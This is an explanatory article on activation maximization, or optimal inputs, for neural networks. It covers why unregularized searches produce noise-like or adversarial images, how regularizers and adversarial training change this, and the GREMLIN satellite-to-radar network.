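# Optimal inputs for neural networks, and why they often look adversarial when the output is not a class

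## What an optimal input is and how it is computed

An optimal input is an image computed to make one chosen number in a trained neural network as large as possible. The number may be a photo classifier's score for the label "pineapple" or the activity of a single unit several layers down. The computation starts with an arbitrary image, often noise, and changes it in small steps that each increase the number slightly. If this works well, the final image shows what that part of the network responds to.

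In the 1950s, the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images one by one while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) open *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, their survey of how to find such images for artificial networks, with that experiment. With an artificial network, the experimenter doesn't have to try images one by one, because the network's derivatives give the direction in which to change the image. Computer scientists mostly call this procedure activation maximization or feature visualization, and atmospheric scientists also call it backward optimization or optimal input. Strictly, the optimal input is the image, and feature visualization is using such images to show what a part of a network responds to.

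A simpler method is to search a large collection of real images for the ones that activate a unit most strongly. These dataset examples are realistic but hard to interpret. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that computing the image from scratch separates the features that cause the response from those that merely tend to appear with them.

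### Networks, outputs and gradients

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. An image enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. Each of these numbers is the activation of a unit, or neuron. In a convolutional network, the kind that matters most here, a layer slides small filters over the grid, often three pixels by three. Pooling layers lower the resolution so that later filters cover larger patches of the original image. Training runs many examples with known answers through the network and repeatedly shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

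A classifier produces scores for a fixed list of classes. ImageNet, the photograph collection usually used as a test bed, has 1,000 classes. A regression network predicts one or more continuous quantities, such as an amount of rain. An image-to-image network produces another image, which in most of the cases that matter here amounts to a regression at every output pixel. *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications* (Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn, 2020) points out that an output unit of an image-to-image network stands for a pixel rather than a class, as it would in a classifier, so the analyst has to pick which pixel to study.

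The receptive field of a unit or output pixel is the region of the input that can affect it. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) lists the sizes for AlexNet, a 2012 classifier used in much of the early work. The field is 11 pixels wide for a unit in the first convolutional layer, 99 in the third, and 195 after the last pooling layer. The class scores depend on the whole image. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn report, citing earlier work, that influence within the field is strongest near the centre and falls off roughly like a bell curve.

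The gradient of a unit with respect to the input is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the unit's activation changes as that value changes. Outside the receptive field every entry is zero. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain the gradient through a linear model. Suppose that the score of class $c$ for an image $I$, written out as one long column of pixel values, is

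$$S_c(I) = w_c^{\top} I + b_c .$$

The gradient is then $w_c$, which has as many entries as the image and can be displayed as one. Near any particular image, a linear function approximates a deep network's nonlinear score, and the weights of that function are the gradient at that image. Backpropagation, which computes derivatives with respect to the network's weights during training, can also compute the derivatives with respect to all the pixels in a single backward pass.

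### The loop

In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues the task is to find

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\, a(x),$$

where $x$ is the image and $a(x)$ is the objective, the number to maximize. The landscape that $a$ forms over the space of images generally has many peaks, so the search finds a local maximum, with no guarantee that it is the highest.

The optimal input depends on the objective. Olah and colleagues list the common options for a classifier. One can maximize a single unit at one position, or a channel, meaning the responses of one filter at all positions. Most of their pictures maximize a channel. Maximizing the activity of a whole layer produces the swirling "DeepDream" images that became popular in 2015. One can also maximize the score of a class. For an image-to-image network, the nearest counterpart of a class score is the value of one output pixel.

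The search starts from an image called the seed. In *Using Machine Learning and Model Interpretation and Visualization Techniques*, a paper about a network that predicts tornadoes, Lagerquist, McGovern and Gagne (2020) consider three options: all zeros, random noise, or a real example. Zeros and noise don't resemble any real storm, so whatever structure appears is new, but the result may be as unrealistic as the seed. A real example makes a realistic result more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Simonyan and colleagues started from zeros. They had subtracted the average training image from all the data, so zeros represented that average, and they added it back at the end.

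The computer then evaluates the gradient at the current image and takes a step along it:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

Researchers choose the step size $\epsilon$ by trial and error. The weights stay fixed and only the pixels change, so Lagerquist and colleagues call the procedure "basically training in reverse". The gradient of a deep network depends on the image, so the computer recalculates it at every step. The loop ends when the objective reaches a set threshold, when it has nearly stopped rising, or after a fixed number of steps. Published step counts range from about 300 to more than 2,500.

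A toy case makes the behaviour of the loop concrete. Let the objective be linear, $a(x) = w \cdot x$, as it is for the input to a unit in the first layer. The gradient is $w$ everywhere, each step adds the same multiple of $w$, and after $t$ steps

$$x_t = x_0 + t\,\epsilon\, w .$$

The image looks more and more like the filter $w$ as the seed's relative contribution shrinks, and the objective grows without limit. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) prevented this in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* by rescaling the image after every step to a fixed norm, $\lVert x\rVert = \rho$, where $\rho$ is the average norm of their training images. In the linear case, the solution is then $x^{*} = \rho\, w/\lVert w\rVert$, which is the filter scaled to norm $\rho$.

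### Scores, probabilities and target values

A classifier offers two numbers for each class, and they make quite different objectives. The network first computes an unbounded score $S_c$ (also called a logit). A final operation, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} .$$

Take two classes with scores 5 and 3. The softmax gives the first a probability of about 0.88. If the second score drops to −1 while the first stays at 5, the probability rises to about 0.998, although the image contains no more evidence for the first class than before. The derivative shows the same thing in general:

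$$\nabla P_c = P_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k\Big).$$

Each step that raises the probability of a class does so partly by lowering the scores of competing classes. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximized the class score instead, and found that maximizing the probability gave less distinct pictures. Olah and colleagues saw the same effect but were less sure of the cause. They suggest that the softmax may be hard to optimize through. This is plausible because the factor $P_c$ at the front of the formula is tiny when the network gives the class almost no probability at the noise seed. But a reformulation meant to ease that difficulty did not help them, so the cause remained uncertain.

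Maximizing the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, however, tends to give an image that also scores highly for "impala", because the animals look alike and the objective does not penalize a high score for "impala". Maximizing the probability or its logarithm can therefore be better for showing what is peculiar to one class, as Nguyen and colleagues note, provided that something else keeps the image recognizable.

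One can also aim at a particular value instead of the largest possible one. Lagerquist and colleagues write $p$ for the network's output and $p^{*}$ for the desired output, and minimize

$$J = (p - p^{*})^2, \qquad x \leftarrow x - 2\alpha\,(p - p^{*})\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x},$$

with $\alpha$ as the step size. While $p$ lies below the target, the update moves along the gradient of $p$ just as before. The step shrinks as the gap closes, and if $p$ overshoots, the direction reverses. The same formula works downwards. From 100 tornado-producing storms to which their network assigned an average tornado probability of 99.2%, Lagerquist and colleagues set the target to zero, and the altered storms came out at 6.9%. For a regression network a target has a further use, since such an output often has no ceiling and "as large as possible" can mean a rainfall rate that no storm has ever produced.

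### Fooling inputs and adversarial examples

Without further constraints, the loop usually produces an image that nobody can recognize. Nguyen and colleagues maximized the "bell pepper" output of a version of AlexNet, starting from a random seed. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured static. Olah and colleagues found the same thing inside their classifier. The image fills with high-frequency patterns, in which brightness jumps from one pixel to the next, even when the step size is carefully tuned.

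A fooling input resembles no real data but still gets a strong or confident output. The name comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced unrecognizable images that good classifiers labelled as digits or everyday objects with more than 99% confidence. They mostly used evolutionary search, which mutates images at random and keeps the best, so the phenomenon does not depend on following gradients. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy use an older term, "rubbish class" examples, for inputs that a person would put in none of the available categories.

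By contrast, an adversarial example, as Goodfellow and colleagues define it, starts with an example from the dataset and adds a small, deliberately worst-case change that leads the model to a wrong answer with high confidence. In their best-known demonstration, they changed each pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and this changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave it. Unlike static, the altered photograph still has a correct label, and the network gets it wrong.

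The same loop tends to produce fooling inputs when the seed is noise, and readily finds adversarial examples when the seed is a photograph. For example, a network may label a barely altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich". Authors often call both kinds of input "adversarial". Olah and colleagues, for instance, write that a search without constraints ends in adversarial examples, although the search they illustrate began with random noise. When a paper reports that optimal inputs were adversarial, it matters what the seed was and whether the final image still resembled real data.

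### Regularizers made by hand

To get a readable picture, researchers steer the search away from noise with a regularizer. In its plainest form this is a penalty $R(x)$ that the objective has to pay:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\big(a(x) - R(x)\big).$$

Every regularizer encodes a prior, explicit or implied, about which inputs are plausible. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that using such a prior is justified because people apply these networks to natural images and are less interested in how they behave on other inputs. The set of natural images is hard to model, so they use crude properties that most photographs share.

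**Pixel size.** Many networks respond more strongly to the same pattern at higher contrast, so an unrestrained search drives pixels to extreme values. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted $\lambda \lVert x\rVert^2$, the sum of squared pixel values times a constant. In the linear toy case this puts the maximum at $x^{*} = w/(2\lambda)$, so that the runaway growth stops and a larger $\lambda$ means a fainter picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi used a steeper penalty,

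$$R_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\left(\frac{\lVert x_{uv}\rVert}{B}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 6,$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image, $x_{uv}$ is the colour vector of one pixel and $B$ is the typical length of such a vector. A pixel at half the typical value costs next to nothing and one at twice the value costs 64 times the usual amount. They also forbade anything above $2B$ outright, but found that the ban alone left many pixels stuck at the limit. What disappears from the picture is glaring, saturated colour. Fine-grained noise of moderate contrast survives.

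**Total variation.** The usual weapon against that noise is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_{TV}(x) \propto \sum_{u,v}\Big[(x_{u+1,v}-x_{u,v})^2 + (x_{u,v+1}-x_{u,v})^2\Big]^{\beta/2}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ controls how strongly the penalty discourages sharp changes. Suppose a row of pixels rises from 0 to 10. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 10 whether the row rises in a single jump or in ten steps of 1. This setting penalizes abrupt changes no more than gradual ones, and Mahendran and Vedaldi saw isolated spikes in their reconstructions. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is 100 for the jump but still 10 for the ten steps. The spikes disappeared, and the image became blurrier. Blurring the image slightly at every optimization step has a similar effect. Both methods remove speckle but also weaken real edges, which are sharp changes too. Some researchers have therefore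 used a bilateral filter, which blurs the image while preserving edges.

**Random shifts, rotations and scalings.** Before each gradient step, the computer moves the image a few pixels in a random direction and may also rotate or resize it slightly. Without an explicit penalty, the search then in effect maximizes the average of the objective over many small displacements. Patterns that still work when shifted a few pixels build up over many steps, while those that work only in exact alignment with the pixel grid gain on one step and lose on the next. This suppresses noise tied to the grid and leaves edges alone. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's example, random shifts brought out larger and crisper structures in the image optimized for AlexNet's "tree frog" output.

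**Fourier coordinates.** Any image is a sum of waves, from slow gradients across the whole frame to ripples two pixels wide, so it can be described by the strengths of those waves instead of by pixel values. Olah and colleagues ran the search in these coordinates, after rescaling them so that every frequency carries equal energy. In photographs the slow waves carry most of the energy, so the rescaling multiplies the coordinate for frequency $f$ by a factor $s(f)$ that falls as $f$ rises. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by the same factor, so each step of plain gradient ascent changes the wave at frequency $f$ by $s(f)^2$ times as much as it would in pixel coordinates. Without the rescaling, switching to waves would not change the search, since it only rotates the axes. Olah and colleagues also measured how the red, green and blue values vary together in the training set and removed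 the correlation.

The resulting images have far less fine noise and develop faster. It is less clear whether the change of coordinates counts as a regularizer. The change leaves every maximum where it was and affects only which one the search reaches and how soon. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether ordinary ascent would reach the same result if it ran long enough. Ordinary ascent was still improving very slowly after long runs, which suggests that the new coordinates only speed up the search. But with all other regularizers switched off, the new coordinates still reduced the high-frequency patterns.

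Their full recipe combines several of these techniques. It runs 2,560 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each coordinate, in Fourier coordinates with decorrelated colours. Each step pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding.

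Olah and colleagues arrange the methods on a spectrum from unrestrained search to dataset examples. The stronger the regularizer, the greater the risk that the picture shows a regularity of the training images instead of something the network uses. Hand-designed regularizers are towards the weak end of the spectrum. As Nguyen and colleagues observe in their survey, these regularizers reproduce only local properties of photographs, and a search for "bell pepper" may still produce pieces of several peppers scattered over the image.

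### From 2009 to the present

Erhan and colleagues gave the method its modern form in 2009, although Mahendran and Vedaldi trace very similar procedures back to the small networks of earlier decades. Erhan and colleagues used two small architectures, trained without labels on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural image patches of 12 by 12. They ran the loop from nine random seeds for each unit, and to their surprise most of the nine ended in roughly the same pattern. Such a pattern, towards which the search moves from many different seeds, is called an attractor. They also fed each unit's optimal pattern to the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit they had computed it for.

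Four years later Simonyan and colleagues applied the loop to a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and said they were the first to do so. Labels made the method easier to use because the analyst knew in advance which output stood for which class. Using only the penalty on pixel size, they obtained images that show several aspects of a class at once. Most later progress came from better regularizers, including total variation and random shifts in 2015. Olah and colleagues brought these together in 2017 and published pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet.

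Their recipe is still in use. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) optimized images in Fourier coordinates for 1,000 steps, with random shifts, scalings and rotations. It tested three convolutional classifiers and a vision transformer, a newer architecture that processes an image as a set of patches. All four networks produced red-and-black spots for "ladybug" and orange-and-black wings for "monarch butterfly", though the transformer's images were more diffuse. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) used activation maximization to check a feature that a second network had extracted from a classifier's activations. The image started as noise, then showed vague circles, and ended with a dimpled texture like a golf ball's.

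For many classifiers, gradient ascent with a few regularizers turns noise into a picture that a person can recognize. But Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn reported that the method always produced adversarial examples for a network that turns satellite images into radar images.

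## Why an unrestricted search ends in noise-like patterns

An unrestricted search fails on classifiers too, as the "bell pepper" static in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues showed. In their 2014 work on fooling inputs, they measured how confident a classifier can be about such images. They started one search from the average ImageNet photograph plus a little noise and followed the gradient of a class probability until that probability reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable. Penalizing large pixel values made them more recognizable and slightly lowered the classifier's confidence.

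Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search gave similar results. For LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that look nothing like digits but that the network classifies as digits with 99.99% confidence. The ImageNet classifier was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. They then used a second, small network to generate each image from the pixel coordinates, which favours symmetry and repetition. The median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs.

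The drawn images reflect more than the quirks of one set of weights. A second ImageNet network with the same architecture but different random starting weights gave them the same top label in about 64% of cases. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, the figure was 17% to 21%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Many of the images also contain real cues, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" and the blue of water with the orange of the animal for "starfish".

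Nguyen and colleagues argue that this happens because a classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image, and so divides the whole space of images into one region per class. The region for "starfish" can be much larger than the part of it that photographs of starfish occupy. A search for high confidence needs only features that distinguish starfish from the other 999 classes, and nothing keeps it near the photographs. Adding the fooling images to the training set as an extra class did not help the digit network, even after 15 rounds, but it did help the ImageNet network, where the median confidence of new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the ImageNet network had partly learned to recognize the drawing method, since it also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures, which people had bred with the same method, into the extra class.

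### A two-pixel example

The difference between detecting a signal and depicting it already appears in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that an image has two pixels. A signal $s$, which the model should report, affects only the first pixel. A disturbance $d$, such as the overall brightness, affects both equally:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d .$$

Let $s$ and $d$ be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Subtracting the second pixel from the first removes the disturbance and leaves $s$. The perfect predictor is therefore $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, with weights $w = (1, -1)$.

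The input of length 1 with the largest output is $w$ scaled to that length, $(0.71, -0.71)$, which gives an output of 1.41. A signal of strength 1 with no disturbance produces the image $(1, 0)$, which also has length 1, but its output is only 1. The optimal input has a higher output because its second pixel, which carries no signal, is darker. This image arises when $s = 1.41$ and $d = -0.71$. The negative disturbance keeps the first pixel small, which leaves room within the length limit for a stronger signal.

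The model is perfect and the search has found the true maximum, but reading $(0.71, -0.71)$ as a picture of the signal would wrongly suggest that the signal brightens one pixel and darkens the other. This happens because the limit on length is the same in every direction in image space, as if all directions were equally plausible. In the data, the two pixels usually rise and fall together. If $s$ and $d$ follow bell curves, the pixels have opposite signs in only a quarter of the images.

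The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes this tendency. It holds the variance of each pixel on the diagonal and their covariance off it:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now limit $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$ instead of the length. Multiplying out gives

$$x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x = x_1^2 - 2x_1x_2 + 2x_2^2 = (x_1 - x_2)^2 + x_2^2 = s^2 + d^2 ,$$

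so each image now costs as much as the signal and disturbance needed to produce it. The image $(0.71, -0.71)$ costs 2.5 and $(1, 0)$ costs 1. With a budget of 1, the largest output comes from spending everything on the signal, and the optimal input is $(1, 0)$. For any linear model the solution under this limit is proportional to $\Sigma w$. Here that gives $(2 - 1,\; 1 - 1) = (1, 0)$, as it should.

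### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they trained linear models to read mental states from brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use the two-pixel case as their first example, with two measurement channels and a heartbeat as the disturbance. They call the weights $w$ a filter, because they extract the signal from the data. The pattern $a$ gives the strength with which the signal appears in each channel. For a model with one output,

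$$a \propto \Sigma w = \mathrm{Cov}\big(x, f(x)\big),$$

so one can compute the pattern by measuring how each channel varies together with the model's output. A filter has to amplify the signal and also cancel the disturbances, and its weights mix the two jobs. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who reads such weights as a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place.

For a linear model, the optimal input of fixed length is the filter, but a person looking at the picture expects to see the pattern. The two have the same shape if the pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is far from true of photographs.

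The correlations in photographs also explain why a filter tends to look like noise. If the statistics are the same everywhere in the image, the waves that make up the image are uncorrelated, and $\Sigma$ multiplies the wave at frequency $f$ by its typical energy $v(f)$. Since $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}a$, the filter contains each wave of the pattern divided by $v(f)$. If the energy falls as $1/f^2$, a wave with ten times the frequency is amplified a hundred times more. Fine detail varies little in photographs, so a model can use it to cancel disturbances or pick up faint signals if it gives that detail large weights.

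Haufe and colleagues saw this in a recording from 59 electrodes on the scalp of a resting person. The filters changed sharply from one electrode to the next, while the patterns were smooth. A single electrical source in the brain accounted for the patterns almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the correlations for the filters were only 0.27 to 0.56.

The same algebra suggests one reason the Fourier coordinates of Olah and colleagues help. These coordinates multiply each wave's gradient step by $v(f)$. For a linear objective, the search therefore moves along $\Sigma w$, towards the pattern, instead of along $w$.

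### The same weights in a classifier

So far the two-pixel model has predicted a continuous quantity. Suppose instead that it has to tell two classes apart. On average $s$ is higher by 1 in class 1 than in class 0, $d$ does not depend on the class, and within each class the covariance is the $\Sigma$ given above. The class averages then differ by $\mu_1 - \mu_0 = (1, 0)$. For bell-shaped classes with equal covariance, the best possible classifier is linear, with weights

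$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = (1, -1).$$

These weights are the same as the regression model's. The optimal input of length 1 is again $(0.71, -0.71)$, and $\Sigma w$ is again $(1, 0)$, the difference between the average members of the two classes. So in the linear case, having a class as the output does not prevent the optimal input from looking adversarial. This is only an illustration, and a deep network might still behave differently for the two kinds of output, but any such difference has to come from something the linear model lacks.

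The misleading weights can even be the largest. In another two-channel example, Haufe and colleagues chose class averages of $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$ and a covariance that links the channels. The best classifier has weights proportional to $(1, 2)$, so the channel that contains no information about the class gets twice the weight of the other. This weight is still useful, because the classifier's output correlates with the label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone.

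Haufe and colleagues also simulated 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid, mixing 10% signal with 60% of a single strong disturbance and 30% noise. Over 100 simulated datasets, the weights of a plain linear classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. All the filters had large weights in a corner of the grid where there was no signal. When they converted the filters into patterns, the correlation rose to between 0.96 and 0.99.

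Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, tested whether any of this carries over to deep networks, using the ImageNet classifier VGG-16. They began with the same two-pixel example as a regression problem and pointed out that the disturbance largely determines the direction of the weights. If the disturbance changes direction, the weights have to turn with it to keep cancelling it, whereas they only need to change in size if the signal changes direction.

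In one experiment on VGG-16, every unit was treated as a small linear model of its input activations. For each unit, the part of those activations that lies along a candidate signal direction was removed, and a linear model was used to recover the unit's output from the remainder. A good direction leaves little to recover. The unit's own weights did fairly well in the first layer but hardly better than random directions in the higher layers. Directions computed from covariances, as in Haufe and colleagues' formula, did much better in the convolutional layers. Most units in this classifier therefore seem to work as filters that cancel disturbances. The test covers single units and their immediate inputs, so it is indirect evidence about the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels.

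### What large and deep networks add

The mismatch grows with more pixels. Suppose the first pixel contains the signal plus 99 independent disturbances, and each of 99 other pixels contains one of those disturbances alone. The perfect predictor subtracts the other 99 pixels from the first. Its optimal input of length 1 has 0.1 in the first pixel and −0.1 in each of the others, so it would look like almost nothing but disturbance. This input gives an output of 10, while an image of the same length containing only the signal gives 1.

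The size of the input has another effect, which Goodfellow and colleagues identified as a cause of adversarial examples. The effects of many small weights add up. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 values. Assume that the score is roughly linear and that each weight has size 0.01. If every value changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit file, in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 6. That is enough to lift a class from a probability of 0.1% to about 30% if the other scores stay the same. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.015. A search along the gradient can therefore raise the output a great deal with changes that are tiny in each pixel and have no visible structure. Nguyen and colleagues cite the same combination of near-linearity and high dimension as a reason for the large regions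 of confident classification far from any data.

Some of the noise may come from how the network computes its gradient. Olah and colleagues did not fully understand the high-frequency patterns, but they suspected that strided convolutions and pooling were an important cause. A strided convolution moves its filter several pixels at a time. If a filter three pixels wide, with all its weights equal to 1, moves along a row with a stride of two, every second pixel lies under two positions of the filter and the pixels in between lie under one. The gradient of the summed outputs along the row is therefore 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. Another layer of the same kind turns this into 3, 2, 3, 1. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small block, so all the other pixels in the block get a gradient of zero. Gradient ascent adds these grid patterns to the image at every step. They cannot be the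 whole explanation, because evolutionary search, which does not use gradients, also produces such noise.

The features that networks learn are another cause. Suppose two features predict a label of +1 or −1. One is a coarse shape of strength 1, which agrees with the label 90% of the time. The other is a fine texture of strength 0.01, which always agrees. Training for accuracy favours the texture. To move the score by one point, the texture needs a weight of 100, whereas the shape needs a weight of 1. The gradient therefore consists almost entirely of texture, and so does the optimal input. The texture is also fragile, because a change of 0.02 reverses it. Ilyas and others (2019) argued that real networks rely on features like this. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) cites them for the idea that adversarial examples may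 work by flipping features that do predict the label. If so, a noise-like optimal input can accurately show what the network uses, even though a person cannot read it.

Engstrom and colleagues show that the features of an ordinary classifier can be fragile. They altered one of two unrelated photographs until its activations in the network's next-to-last layer, which are used to compute the class, nearly matched those of the other. The altered photograph still looked almost the same as before.

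### Networks trained against small changes

Adversarial training is meant to remove such features. It first looks for the small change $\delta$ that does most harm to each training image, and then minimizes the average error on the changed images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L_\theta$ for the error and $\varepsilon$ for the largest change allowed. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 in the example with shape and texture, the adversary can reverse the texture at will but hardly affects the shape.

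Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with both ordinary and adversarial training, on ImageNet and on a version of it with nine broad classes. They used gradient ascent without a regularizer to find images that maximized single units in the next-to-last layer. The images from ordinary networks often resembled the starting image or contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out, while those from adversarially trained networks showed recognizable features. In these networks, a given unit produced the same concept whether the search began from noise or from a photograph, and the test photographs that activated the unit most strongly also showed that concept. Engstrom and colleagues also ran a regularized search on an ordinary VGG-16, with random shifts and rotations, but the resulting images were still much harder to interpret than those from the adversarially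 trained networks.

They judged the pictures by eye, and they maximized hidden units instead of class scores. Even so, the comparison shows that neither the architecture nor the presence of classes determines on its own whether an unrestricted search produces a readable picture. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ only in their training. Both have the same strided convolutions, pooling and number of input pixels, and both sort photographs into the same classes.

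Part of the reason can be worked out for linear models. The most harmful change of length $\varepsilon$ lowers the output $w \cdot x$ by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$, so adversarial training in effect penalizes long gradients. A close relative, a penalty of $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ added to the squared error, is easy to solve in the two-pixel example:

$$w \propto (1 + \lambda,\, -1).$$

Without a penalty, the optimal input points along the filter $(1, -1)$. With $\lambda = 1$ the optimal input of length 1 is $(0.89, -0.45)$, and with $\lambda = 9$ it is about $(0.99, -0.10)$. As the penalty grows, the filter turns towards the pattern $(1, 0)$. The model becomes less accurate because it no longer cancels the disturbance completely, and at $\lambda = 1$ the mean squared error has risen from 0 to 0.4. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, a squared penalty on the classifier's weights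 also brought them closer to the true pattern, raising the correlation from 0.44 to 0.76.

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, using a variant of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the allowed change shrinks, training selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one that minimizes a combination of average gradient size and network complexity. The measure of gradient size depends on the adversary. If the adversary may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, training penalizes the sum of the absolute gradient values, which favours gradients that are zero at most pixels. Lunk and colleagues also found such sparse gradients in much deeper networks, including a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. But when they limited the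 length of the change instead, as Engstrom and colleagues had done, the gradients did not become sparser. Sparsity therefore doesn't explain the readable pictures of 2019, although a penalty on long gradients still might.

Another proposed explanation is that ordinary training leaves a classifier's gradients undetermined. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of a standard classifier can change arbitrarily without affecting its error or accuracy. For example, adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score changes the gradient of every score by $\nabla g$ but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Adding $g$ to the output of a regression network trained on squared error would change its predictions, so in this respect a class score is a worse objective than a regression output. The same paper argues that adversarial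 training makes gradients harder to manipulate, because its error depends on an attack that follows them. This can hold for the gradients of the probabilities but not for those of the raw scores, because adding $g$ doesn't change the adversarial error either.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) draws on a 2023 argument that gradients look meaningful when they lie along the directions in which the task-relevant part of the data varies. In the two-pixel example, that direction is $(1, 0)$. The paper describes attacks on face-recognition networks that aimed to reconstruct the faces of people in the training data. In these attacks, the gradients of adversarially trained networks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

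*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) returns to the oversized regions that Nguyen and colleagues described in 2014. It examines the set of images that a network accepts as matching a concept and estimates the set's dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which it extends. One of the networks is CLIP, which matches images to captions instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Images sampled from the set that CLIP accepts for "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise, and so do those for a meaningless string of letters. More robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and random images lay further from those sets, so a search that starts from noise has to change the image more before such a network accepts it.

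## The satellite-to-radar network on which the method failed

Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn studied a network called GREMLIN, short for "GOES Radar Estimation via Machine Learning to Inform NWP". GOES is a series of American weather satellites, and NWP stands for numerical weather prediction. In *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator*, Hilburn, Ebert-Uphoff and Miller (2020) explain that some American forecasting models use radar images to start storms in the right places at the beginning of a forecast. But mountains block the radar beams in much of the western United States, and coverage over the ocean is poor. The satellites observe these places every few minutes, but they mostly measure the tops of clouds, while radar measures the rain and hail inside. GREMLIN was therefore built to estimate the radar image from the satellite image.

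### The network and its training

GREMLIN takes in four channels on a grid of 256 by 256 pixels. Each pixel is 3 km wide, so the image covers 768 km in each direction. Three channels are infrared measurements at wavelengths of 3.9, 6.9 and 10.3 micrometres, converted to temperatures. Tall storm clouds have cold tops, and Hilburn and colleagues inverted the scale so that colder pixels get higher values. The fourth channel is the lightning density over 15 minutes. At every pixel, the network outputs the composite reflectivity, which is the strongest radar echo in the column of air above that pixel. Its unit, dBZ, is logarithmic, so 10 dBZ more means ten times the reflectivity.

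The network is an encoder-decoder with only 47,457 weights. Each of its three encoding blocks applies 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels and then halves the resolution by max pooling. Each of its three decoding blocks applies 32 filters and doubles the resolution. A final layer combines the 32 values at each pixel into one estimate.

GREMLIN has no dense layers, in which every unit is connected to all units of the previous layer, so each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels. The receptive field, the input region that can affect a unit, is 3 pixels wide after the first convolution, 22 at the end of the encoder and 50 (150 km) at the output. If the objective is a single output pixel, the search can change at most 2,500 of the seed's 65,536 pixels in each channel.

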